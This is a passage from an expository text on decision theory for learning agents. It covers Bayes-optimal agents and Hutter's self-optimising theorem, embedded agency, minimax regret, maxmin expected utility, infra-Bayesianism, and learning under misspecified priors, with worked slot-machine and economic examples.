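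Passive prediction is easier because the forecaster sees the outcome whatever the forecast was. Someone who expects sunshine still sees the rain. The agent with the two levers predicts a reward of 0.5 each time it pulls A, and receives it, so its forecasts are never wrong. The bounds on mistakes still hold, but they only limit errors about what the agent observes, and it never observes the reward it is missing from the other lever.

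### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

Hutter calls a policy *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward per step approaches the informed-optimal average as the agent's lifespan grows. Strictly, this is a sequence of policies, one for each lifespan. He proves that if a class has any self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too, for every prior that gives each environment in the class nonzero weight.

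The proof is short. Define the *shortfall* of a policy in an environment as the informed-optimal value minus the policy's value. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest prior-weighted average value, so it also has the lowest prior-weighted average shortfall. If p is any other policy, then

w · (Bayes-optimal shortfall in μ) ≤ average Bayes-optimal shortfall ≤ average shortfall of p.

The first inequality holds because the other environments can only add to the average. Dividing by w shows that if the average shortfall of p per step goes to zero, so does the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall per step in the true environment.

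Consider the two levers without discounting, for an agent with m pulls. Let p be the policy of trying B once, then staying with B if it pays and switching to A if it doesn't. This policy loses nothing if B pays and 0.5 if B is dead, so with a prior of 0.05 on B paying, its average shortfall is 0.475. The Bayes-optimal agent's average shortfall can't be larger, so it can lose at most 0.475/0.05 = 9.5 if B pays. An agent that always pulled A would lose 0.5 per pull in that case and exceed the limit after 19 pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent must therefore try B whenever m is above 19, and direct calculation confirms this. With γ = 0.9 and the same prior, the Bayes-optimal agent never tried B.

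The guarantee is much weaker than the one for forecasting. A forecaster's bound grows only with ln(1/w), where w is its prior on the truth, whereas here the bound is multiplied by 1/w. With a prior of one in a million, the forecaster in the table makes at most 46 extra mistakes, but the acting agent's shortfall could be up to a million times the average shortfall of p. The agent's shortfall per step still goes to zero, though this may take a very long time.

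Hutter also proves a version with discounting, in which a single policy acts forever and we compare values from step k onwards as k grows. The proof replaces prior weights with posterior weights, and it works because the posterior weight on the true environment does not tend to zero. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because one condition is easy to misread. The comparison policies must come close to the informed-optimal value from the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent's own actions produce. A policy that explores well along its own history does not necessarily meet this condition, because the Bayes-optimal agent may have acted differently. Hutter notes that the Bayes-optimal agent's histories are hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for all sequences of actions.

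### Which classes qualify

Hutter's main example is the class of *ergodic* MDPs. He defines an MDP with finitely many states as ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, though many authors require this of every policy. In an ergodic MDP, no mistake can permanently cut the agent off from part of the environment. The comparison policy is crude. It acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. If the random phase takes about m^(2/3) steps out of m, the average shortfall per step is at most a constant times m^(−1/3), so a lifespan 1,000 times longer makes the bound ten times smaller. Bandit problems are a special case of ergodic MDPs. Hutter adds that some POMDPs and repeated games also qualify, but leaves the proofs for elsewhere.

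With discounting, the share of the remaining value lost to the random phase must approach zero. Hutter's condition is that the ratio of successive discount weights approaches 1, which weights of 1/k² satisfy. At step 100, about half of the remaining weight lies on the next 100 steps, and at step 10,000 about half lies on the next 10,000. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, so it can always run another round of experiments without losing much of the remaining value. A constant γ fails the condition because a random phase of a given length uses up the same share at every age. Leike confirms that with a fixed horizon, a Bayes-optimal agent can fail even in ergodic MDPs. This is a serious limitation, since a constant γ is the usual choice in reinforcement learning.

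The class of all computable environments does not qualify. Leike repeats an example from Hutter's later work with two environments. In one, the first action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and β leads to 1 forever, and in the other the actions are swapped. Very short programs can generate both. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two, so no policy is self-optimising for the class and the theorem does not apply.

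Irreversible choices like these are only part of the problem. Laurent Orseau proved, as Leike reports, that no Bayes-optimal policy reaches the informed-optimal value in every computable environment, even in the limit. His argument uses an environment where the agent can earn 1/2 at every step, and where exploring means a stretch without reward that gets longer the later it begins. If the agent kept exploring, its value at the start of each stretch would approach zero, and by on-policy value convergence so would its own estimate of that value. But the agent always gives this environment some weight, so it knows that staying put is worth more than that. At some point it therefore stops exploring for good. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards exploring leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent stops exploring in that environment too, so it keeps earning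 1/2 and never discovers the higher reward.

### Can the agent tell whether its prior contains the truth?

All of these guarantees depend on the true environment having positive prior weight, and critics can object that the agent cannot check this from its own beliefs and observations. It can compare its candidates with one another, but not with an environment it left out. Its mixture assigns probability 1 to the truth being on the list, and therefore to its predictions converging, but it would do the same with any other list. For example, suppose an agent's candidates are coins with different biases, and it watches a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. It becomes nearly certain that the coin is fair, just as it would if the coin were fair.

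The usual reply is to make the class so broad that it is unlikely to leave out the true environment. Leike considers the assumption weak if the class contains, say, all computable environments. That class includes every POMDP with finitely many states and computable probabilities, and most if not all problems in AI fit into it. Leike also argues from physics that nothing we know suggests the universe is incomputable. Quantum mechanics and general relativity, as they stand, are computable theories, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only finite information and change state only finitely often per second.

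The universal prior can even support good predictions in some environments outside its class. Leike's example is a coin whose bias is a number no program can compute. The forecaster assigns probability zero to the coin's true long-run frequency, so it never learns it. But its class includes candidates with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, and the fraction of its next-toss forecasts that are inaccurate approaches zero.

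This reply relies on evidence about what kind of world we live in, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. The agent still cannot confirm that its prior has a grain of truth. One known gap is that AIXI's prior may leave out an environment that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is itself incomputable. Meulemans and colleagues, who study agents that must predict each other, call securing the grain of truth a "central and non-trivial challenge".

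Broadening the class also weakens the guarantees. In an ergodic MDP, a Bayes-optimal agent that is patient enough eventually does as well as one that knows the environment, but a robot that can drive off a cliff is not in an ergodic MDP. The class of all computable environments very plausibly contains the robot's world, but in that class the agent is guaranteed only to learn the value of its own policy, which may not be a good one.

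## The case against relying on a single prior

AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the computable environments its prior covers. Critics of single-prior agents see this as more than a technicality. They argue that a real agent is part of the world it has to learn about, so it cannot list complete descriptions of that world and count on the true one being among them. Some conclude that agents need decision rules that require less than a full probability distribution.

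### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate model of it in full detail. She therefore cannot store the list of candidate environments that a Bayesian learner needs, because she cannot store even one that is correct.

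A robot with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory contents. If the rest of the world holds another m bits, the world has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible states, too many for the robot to give each one a different memory content. A complete model of the world would also have to describe the robot's memory, which contains the model.

One can object that a description may be far shorter than the thing it describes. Leike's case for a computable universe relies on this, since the laws of physics might fit into a short program. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true physics and the starting conditions and still work out the consequences only very roughly. But the agent needs those consequences to apply Bayes' rule, because they determine how probable each candidate program makes its observations. A machine inside the world cannot in general simulate the whole world, itself included, in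 time to use the answer. It might have the true program on its list without knowing how much weight to give it. Standard Bayesian theory rules this out by assuming that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

The argument does not make a prior useless. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the logarithmic bound on a mixture's predictive loss holds relative to every candidate on the list, true or false. If a false candidate forecasts well, the mixture will forecast nearly as well. But the bound covers only forecasts, so it does not show that the agent will act well.

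### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew his theory had this limit. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states and three acts give six outcomes to rank, which is easy to do in his theory. But "the sixth egg is good" is not a full state of the world, because the value of an omelette depends on many other things, such as who is hungry.

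Savage contrasted two proverbs. Taken to the extreme, "Look before you leap" means considering every possible state of the world and choosing a single policy for the rest of life. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and said nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. "Cross that bridge when you come to it" means dealing with small, separate problems, and he intended his postulates for these. He could give no general rule for isolating a small world from the large one, and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

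Solving the belief process is looking before leaping in Savage's sense, because Bellman's equation determines the agent's response to every possible future observation before it takes its first action. Savage's theorem therefore gives good reason to put a prior on the two slot machines, but much less reason to put one on everything that might ever happen to a robot.

### A guarantee in every environment

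*Minimax regret* drops the prior but keeps the list of candidate environments. A policy's regret in an environment is its shortfall from the informed-optimal value. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest.

In the two-pull problem with a safe machine and an unknown one, playing safe has a regret of 0.6 if the unknown machine is good and 0 if it is bad. Trying the unknown machine and staying only if it pays has a regret of 0.03 if the machine is good and 0.48 if it is bad. The agent can lower its maximum expected regret further by randomising. If it follows the second policy with probability 0.57 and otherwise plays safe, its expected regret is 0.274 in both cases, and no policy has a lower maximum.

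With many pulls, the aim is a regret that grows more slowly than the number of pulls, in every environment of the class. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews the standard method for bandits with a fixed reward distribution for each arm. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB, computes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus of 2√(ln N / t), where N is the planned number of pulls and t is how often the agent has pulled that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm wins either because it is good or because the agent knows little about it, and in the second case pulling it shrinks the bonus. With K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the expected regret is at most

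8√(K N ln N) + 3K.

For two arms and a million pulls, this comes to about 0.04 per pull. No policy can keep its regret below √(KN)/10 in every such bandit, so UCB's worst-case regret is within a slowly growing factor of the best possible.

The guarantee is appealing because it needs no judgement about which bandit is likely, but it also cannot use such a judgement. Suppose we add a third candidate bandit to the two-pull problem, one whose unknown machine never pays. The minimax-regret agent now experiments with probability 0.51 instead of 0.57, even if everyone considers the new candidate absurd. The choice of class influences the agent much as a prior would, but the designer can only include or exclude each environment. Some classes also allow no useful guarantee, such as those in which the first action might be an irreversible mistake.

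### A set of priors

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1989. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the agent has a set of priors, scores each policy by its lowest expected value across the set, and picks the policy with the highest score. If the set contains only one prior, this is ordinary Bayesian choice.

Kosoy motivates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns is a named colour. People usually don't care which colour is named, but they value tickets on the second urn less. No single prior produces this pattern. If p is the probability of drawing red from the second urn, its red and black tickets are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars. These add up to $100, so they can't both be less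 than $50. An agent that lets p range from 0.4 to 0.6 values each ticket at $40, its lowest expected payout over that range.

Such an agent can gain by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on, because the bet then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and so is worth $50. A Bayesian agent never gains from randomising, but Gilboa and Schmeidler chose axioms that allow for such a gain. They weakened the independence condition behind expected utility so that it applies only when the agent mixes both options with the same sure prize, and added that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. From these and some technical conditions they derived a unique closed, convex set of priors, much as Savage had derived a single prior.

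The two-pull problem shows how far the rules can diverge.

| Rule | Chance of trying the unknown machine first | Value if it is good | Value if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, prior 0.5 on "good" | 1 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Minimax regret | 0.57 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Maxmin, prior on "good" from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Maxmin, prior on "good" from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.72 |

In this problem the maxmin agent behaves like a Bayesian that has adopted the gloomiest prior in the set.

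### Hypotheses that leave things open

Minimax regret and maxmin expected utility don't help Emmy by themselves, because every item on the list is still a complete environment. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began to publish in 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says its purpose is to analyse reinforcement learning when we can't assume that the environment is in the hypothesis class.

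An infra-Bayesian hypothesis Θ gives a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the next percept, whereas an ordinary candidate gives a single distribution. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always in the set. Within the set, the real distribution may change from step to step, and may depend on the whole history, in ways the hypothesis doesn't describe. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

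Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The one-line hypothesis "even bits are 0 with probability 1, and odd bits are 1 with some probability between 0 and 1" is true of every such sequence, even if no computer could generate the odd bits. An ordinary hypothesis must also give a probability for every odd bit, and a list of such hypotheses may well contain none that gets them all right.

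The value of a policy under Θ is the worst it can expect from any environment that obeys Θ:

V(π, Θ) = min of V(π, ν) over all environments ν consistent with Θ.

Suppose the agent can guess each bit or pass, and earns 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for passing. It should guess 0 on the even bits. On the odd bits, even a random guess guarantees only 0.5 on average, so the agent should pass. This strategy earns an average of 0.8 per step, whatever the odd bits are.

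An agent with several hypotheses can give each one a prior weight w(Θ) and choose the policy π that maximises Σ w(Θ) · V(π, Θ). The framework therefore keeps a prior over hypotheses and drops only the requirement that each hypothesis assign a probability to everything.

### Updating a set

Updating a set of distributions by applying Bayes' rule to each one separately can make an agent abandon its own plan. Consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent wins a prize of 1 if the ball drawn is green. If it isn't green, the agent is told so, guesses red or blue, and wins the prize if the guess is right.

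Before the draw, the plan "name blue" wins on blue and on green, so its chance of winning is exactly 2/3. The plan "name red" wins on red and on green, and its chance of winning could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore plans to name blue. Then it hears that the ball is not green. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1, and that of blue between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches, although the announcement was part of the plan from the start.

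Kosoy and Appel avoid this by storing two things for each distribution. One is a measure m, which consists of the original probabilities of the outcomes that remain possible, without scaling them up to 1. The other is a number b, the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. The agent scores a continuation with reward f by

E(f) = min over the set of [m(f) + b],

where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. If the green share is g, then b is g. Naming blue scores (2/3 − g) + g = 2/3, and naming red scores at least 1/3 + g, which is 1/3 in the worst case. The agent names blue, as it had planned.

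The full update also shifts and rescales the scores so that a guaranteed reward of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 scores 1. The scores in the urn example already meet this condition. When there are several hypotheses, the update multiplies each one's weight by the difference between its scores for those two rewards before rescaling. For a hypothesis that consists of a single distribution, this difference is the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

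The drawback of consistency is that the agent's beliefs depend on rewards it would have received in branches that never occurred. A Bayesian can forget those branches once it knows they did not happen.

### What the theory can prove

Kosoy studies imprecise bandits, where nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions. In every round, the agent pulls an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. Regret against a hypothesis about the sets is the best total reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known them, minus the lowest expected total its policy can receive when the adversary must choose from them.

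One example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split. An ordinary bandit model would require a stable split. The usual adversarial models would require the reward to depend on the light settings in some regular way, but drivers may change their habits abruptly.

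Kosoy's algorithm, a relative of UCB, keeps the set of hypotheses that still fit the data and plays the best arm of the most optimistic one until the results narrow the set. Its expected regret over N rounds grows like √N, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the growth rate for ordinary bandits. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- a hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm;
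- the restrictions are linear equations, so "the average is 0.5" can qualify and "the average is at least 0.5" does not;
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply;
- a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis, and enters the equations linearly.

The ban on inequalities is a limitation, since "at least" is a natural way to state partial knowledge. Kosoy shows that the ban would be hard to lift in general. For a family of problems close to ones with inequalities, the regret of any policy over N rounds grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. With D = 21 that is N^0.9, so the regret per round falls very slowly at best. The algorithm also requires N in advance, and Kosoy leaves open how to run it efficiently.

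Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a form of reinforcement learning. Their *robust MDP* has a set of possible transition distributions for each state and action, and the environment may use a different one each time. With finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length that restart from the same state, and a limit on reward per episode, they prove that regret over T episodes grows at most like √T, where the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). When T rises by a factor of a million, the new bound on regret per episode falls by a factor of 1,000 and the old one by a factor of 100. They measure regret against the best guaranteed value because the more ambitious comparison with the best policy in hindsight can force losses that grow exponentially with episode length.

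The algorithm makes forecasts by treating each hypothesis as a gambler in a betting market and setting the odds so that the gamblers' total wealth never changes. A gambler with a true hypothesis profits, on average, whenever the odds fall outside the set its hypothesis allows. Its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the odds can't stray far or often. With n hypotheses, the total forecasting error against a true one stays below ln(2n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, however many rounds there are. For a thousand hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 12. The bound closely resembles the Bayesian ln(1/w), but it holds even when the true hypothesis describes only part of the environment's behavior.

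Like the bandit result, this one is about how much data an agent needs. The algorithm for robust MDPs is not computationally efficient, so Emmy could not yet use it. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same √T growth.

### Averaging the set away

A Bayesian can reply that a set of priors is an unfinished prior. If an agent isn't sure whether the chance of red is 0.4 or 0.6, it can weight the two possibilities and average them. This gives it a single probability, which it can use to maximise expected value as usual.

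Wald's theorem strengthens this reply. In the two-pull problem, the minimax-regret policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that assigns probability 0.457 to the good machine. Under conditions like Wald's, maxmin policies are also Bayes-optimal for some prior in the set.

A maxmin agent does not act on the same prior in every problem, though. Offered a ticket on red, the agent with the second urn behaves as if red had probability 0.4, and offered a ticket on black, it behaves as if red had 0.6. The rewards determine which prior it uses. To a Bayesian this is incoherent. The agent refuses a red ticket at $45 and a black ticket at $45 when each comes alone, although together they cost $90 and pay $100 for certain. (It would buy the pair if someone offered both at once.)

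Defenders answer that averaging assumes knowledge the agent doesn't have. If an agent averages over the odd bits by treating each as a fair coin, it becomes certain that half of them will be 1 in the long run, although it began with no information about them. With a more elaborate average, the agent avoids that particular belief but takes on others. Emmy would also have to average over complete environments, which she cannot store.

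Bayesians have a good answer to the bit-sequence example. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of Solomonoff's universal predictor learns that the even bits are 0, however the odd bits behave. So a predictor with a single, rich enough prior can learn a partial pattern even if the prior doesn't contain the true sequence. But the unnormalised version can miss very simple patterns of this kind, the universal predictor is incomputable, and the theorem covers only prediction, not action.

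### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Worst-case rules are known for making agents too cautious to act. If the set of priors is wide enough, a maxmin agent never tries the unknown machine, and it behaves as if the environment were chosen to harm it, even when it wasn't.

Appel and Kosoy answer that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class also takes advantage of friendlier environments. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest reward that any of them guarantees. Suppose the odd bits in the sequence are 1 with a probability that drifts unpredictably between 0.7 and 0.95. The hypothesis that odd bits are arbitrary is true and guarantees 0.8 per step. The hypothesis that they are 1 with probability at least 0.7 is also true, and combined with the rule for even bits it guarantees 0.85. An agent with this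 combined hypothesis in its class will learn to earn at least 0.85 per step.

Critics of infra-Bayesianism have also found that its guarantee can be too easy to meet. For example, an agent might receive a windfall of 0 or 10 at each step, which it can't control, and earn another 1 if it chooses X but nothing if it chooses Y. Its only hypothesis places no limits on the windfalls. In the worst case every windfall is 0, so the most the agent can guarantee is 1 per step, by always choosing X. A policy that chooses Y whenever past windfalls have averaged at least 1 per step never falls more than 1 behind this guarantee in total, so it has almost no regret. If windfalls are frequent, though, the policy gives up a reward of 1 at almost every step and gains nothing in return.

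A larger class of hypotheses can rule this policy out. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the expected windfall is at least 5 at every step, it could guarantee 6 per step under that hypothesis, while the wasteful policy would guarantee only about 5. Defenders add that a natural algorithm would not waste rewards in this way. For example, an algorithm that follows the most optimistic surviving hypothesis chooses Y only if Y might yield a reward under some hypothesis.

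Critics then worry about how large the class of hypotheses must be. The agent needs a hypothesis that accounts for most of its good luck, or the luck will make up for its mistakes. Hypotheses about the average windfall in each block of a hundred steps are not enough if good and bad spells keep getting longer, since a bad spell will eventually fill a whole block. Nobody has described a class that is rich enough to keep the agent from wasting its luck this way in realistic environments and small enough to fit inside the agent. Until someone does, the proven guarantees for a complicated world are fairly weak, though they still cover cases where a single-prior agent has no guarantee.

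The bounds also require that some hypothesis in the class be true. This is far easier to satisfy than having the complete environment on the list. Including the hypothesis "anything may happen" always satisfies it, but that hypothesis guarantees only the reward available in the worst imaginable world. A more useful hypothesis can be false. For example, if each even bit has a small chance of being 1, the rule that even bits are always 0 is false, and the guarantee of 0.8 per step no longer holds. The designer can loosen the rule to "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99", which lowers the guarantee only to 0.795. But if the exceptions come at fixed steps, such as every thousandth, the looser rule is also false, because the probability of a 0 at those steps is zero.

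## What happens when the true environment is missing from the prior

A prior can be wrong in two ways. It may include every environment the agent could face but weight them badly, which experience can correct. Or it may give the true environment a probability of zero, and then no amount of data will raise that probability. An agent with this second kind of prior can plan perfectly in its mixture environment and still keep losing reward forever.

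### The closest wrong hypothesis

Suppose an agent watches a series of independent observations that come from a distribution μ, and μ is not on its list. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how badly a candidate ν fits:

D(μ ‖ ν) = Σ μ(e) · ln(μ(e) / ν(e)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations e. The divergence is zero if ν equals μ and positive otherwise, and its unit is the *nat*. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the candidates with the smallest divergence. Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum with one term per observation, and its average per observation settles at the difference between the two divergences. Even a small difference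 makes the odds grow exponentially.

An agent can play a safe machine that pays 0.8 on every pull or a second machine that pays either 1 or nothing. Its prior allows only two success rates for the second machine, 0.9 and 0.2, and treats them as equally likely. The true rate is 0.65. The divergence from the truth is 0.227 nats for the 0.9 hypothesis and 0.477 for the 0.2 hypothesis, so each pull of the second machine favours 0.9 by about 0.25 nats on average. After 100 such pulls, the odds for 0.9 are typically around 70 billion to one. The agent is then practically certain that the second machine is better, and for as long as it plays, it earns an average of 0.15 less per pull than it would from the safe machine.

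Leike's weakest guarantee, that an agent learns the value of its own policy, also fails here. This agent expects 0.9 per pull, receives 0.65 and never adjusts its forecast. With γ = 0.99, it values its policy at 90, but the policy is worth 65, and playing the safe machine would be worth 80.

A statistician looking at the agent's record would quickly reject a success rate of 0.9, because at that rate the chance of 65 or fewer successes in 100 pulls is less than one in a billion. The agent doesn't reject it, because its only other candidate is 0.2, which fits the record even worse.

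If the list also includes 0.65, with a prior of one in a million, each pull of the second machine favours 0.65 over 0.9 by 0.227 nats on average. After about 60 pulls, the two values are about equally probable. The agent then moves to the safe machine, having lost about 9 in total.

The agent can still act well if the prior doesn't contain the exact truth. If the candidates were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the agent would end up believing in 0.6 or 0.7, both false. Under either belief it would play the safe machine, which is correct. Its reward depends on whether the best action under the closest hypothesis is also the best action in the true environment.

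The "closest" hypothesis is the one that best predicts observations, and rewards may be a small part of what an agent observes. Suppose a robot with a camera has two hypotheses. One is slightly better at predicting the flicker of the lights, and the other is right about which door leads to the charger. If the flicker contributes more nats per step than the door does, the posterior will settle on the hypothesis with the wrong door. Even on the slot machine, the closest hypothesis can differ from the numerically nearest one. A true success rate of 0.57 is nearer to 0.9 than to 0.2, but an agent that kept pulling would converge to 0.2. The tipping point is about 0.58, because each failure counts heavily against the 0.9 hypothesis.

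When two hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the agent's beliefs may never settle, as Berk had already found. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a fair coin and an agent that allows only a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead. After 10,000 tosses one side is typically ahead by about 100, and the agent is all but certain of one hypothesis. Later the other side takes the lead and the agent becomes just as certain of the other hypothesis, and these reversals continue indefinitely.

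With a continuum of hypotheses, many may fit equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) refines Berk's theorem for this case and finds that the posterior settles on a subset of them, favouring those that need fewer coincidences to fit. For example, a hypothesis that lies on a line of equally good hypotheses has an advantage over one that fits only at an isolated setting of its parameters. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that even when the model is very flexible, the posterior still concentrates near the points closest to the truth that the prior allows, under conditions that also determine how fast. A richer prior helps by including points closer to the truth.

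### When the agent chooses its own data

Berk took the observations as given, but an agent can stop playing a slot machine and so stop observing its payouts. Suppose our agent starts at even odds and gives up on the second machine for good once the probability it assigns to 0.9 falls below 1/20. An unlucky start pushes it below that line about 52% of the time, and the agent then collects 0.8 per pull from the safe machine, which is the best it could do. The other 48% of the time, it stays on the second machine forever. So the agent does better if early bad luck makes it quit, and an agent that tolerates more failures before giving up is more likely to end up on the worse machine.

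Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, analyse this problem in continuous time, with payoffs blurred by Gaussian noise. For Gaussian noise, the closest hypothesis is simply the one with the nearest mean, so the tipping point between 0.9 and 0.2 moves to 0.55. If the machine's true mean is below that, the agent switches to the safe machine eventually, with probability 1. Above it, the agent has some positive probability of staying forever. (They assume it starts out optimistic enough to try the machine at all.)

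Their main example has a seller who must choose among three prices. She considers two hypotheses about demand, and neither is true.

| Price | Profit under hypothesis 1 | Profit under hypothesis 0 | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

If she is fairly sure of hypothesis 1, she charges the high price and expects a profit of 1. She gets −1.3, which is closer to the −3 that hypothesis 0 predicts, so her belief drifts towards hypothesis 0. Once she is fairly sure of that, she charges the low price, gets −1.3 again, and drifts back, because the best price under each hypothesis produces evidence against that hypothesis.

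Both hypotheses predict the same profit at the middle price, so the seller learns nothing there and can settle on it. An impatient seller eventually does, and loses 0.3 per unit of time. A patient seller expects to gain a lot from finding out which hypothesis is true, so she never chooses the middle price and loses 1.3 per unit of time. The switch comes at a discount rate of 6/σ², where σ is the size of the noise. If one of her hypotheses had been true, enough patience would have led her to the best price with probability 1. The patient seller overvalues information because Bellman's equation calculates its value as if one of her hypotheses were true, and here neither is.

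Fudenberg and colleagues argue that a strict Bayesian seller need not reject her model, even if she notices that she keeps changing her mind. With Gaussian noise, every record of payoffs has some chance of occurring under her model, so the cycles are unlikely but not impossible. They also suggest reading their results as a prediction of what happens before a less strict agent tests its model and rejects it.

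Cycling requires the best-fitting hypothesis to change with the agent's action. In the two-hypothesis model, if one hypothesis is closest to the truth whatever the agent does, beliefs converge at every discount rate.

Esponda and Pouzo extend the analysis to MDPs. They start from the Bellman equation of the belief process and ask whether, in the long run, one can replace it with an ordinary MDP in which the belief no longer changes. For a policy that visits state s and takes action a in a share m(s, a) of all steps, they measure the misfit of a transition rule ν as

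K(m, ν) = Σ m(s, a) · D(P(· | s, a) ‖ ν(· | s, a)),

where P is the true rule. State–action pairs that the agent never visits count for nothing. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a policy and a set of visiting shares that hold each other in place: some belief confined to the best-fitting rules makes the policy optimal, and the policy produces the shares under which those rules fit best. With finitely many states and actions and some regularity conditions, at least one always exists.

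In one of their examples, a worker knows what wages are on offer but not how often offers come. She thinks the chance of an offer is the same in every period, but people lose their jobs more often in bad times, when offers are also scarcer. For illustration, suppose good and bad times are equally common, the chance of an offer is 0.6 in good times and 0.2 in bad, and the chance of being fired is 0.1 in good times and 0.3 in bad. Offers then come 40% of the time on average, but only 30% of the time to someone who has just lost a job. The worker observes offers only when she is out of work, so her estimate ends up between 30% and 40%.

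A low estimate leads the worker to accept lower wages, so she spends more of her life in work. More of her spells out of work then begin with a firing, which lowers her estimate further. With wages spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, she settles on an estimate of 0.374 and accepts any wage above 0.294. A worker who understood the economy would accept only wages above 0.315. The loss is modest, but more data won't remove it, because her own policy keeps generating data that support her estimate.

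In another of their examples, an investor saves a larger share of his income in periods that, unknown to him, are bad for productivity. He concludes that investment pays less than it does, and invests too little.

Replacing the belief process with a fixed MDP in the long run is also valid only under a condition. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a sufficiently impatient agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For patient agents, they also require that the agent expects to learn nothing more, whatever it does. They show why with an agent that can take a safe 2/3 now or pay 1/3 for the chance to invest in the next period. The risky investment offered then will be worth either 3 or 0, and an agent that freezes its belief at even odds values it at 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, this agent values waiting at 1.09, so it pays. But the unknown fact determines which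 investment is offered, and the one offered is always worthless. An agent that updates its belief will realise this when the offer arrives and take the safe 2/3 instead. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.3 to that agent, so it takes the safe payment at the start. The frozen-belief agent goes wrong because it treats the average environment as an ordinary MDP with a fixed belief, even though its prior is not misspecified.

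An agent may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists, as the patient seller shows. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that even if behaviour never settles, beliefs stay close to the best-fitting models for the actions taken so far. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack show in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021) that only *uniform* equilibria, where the agent's action is optimal under every best-fitting belief, can be long-run outcomes. If several hypotheses fit equally well but different actions are optimal under them, the agent's beliefs can keep moving among them, as they did with the fair coin.

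### Right environments, wrong weights

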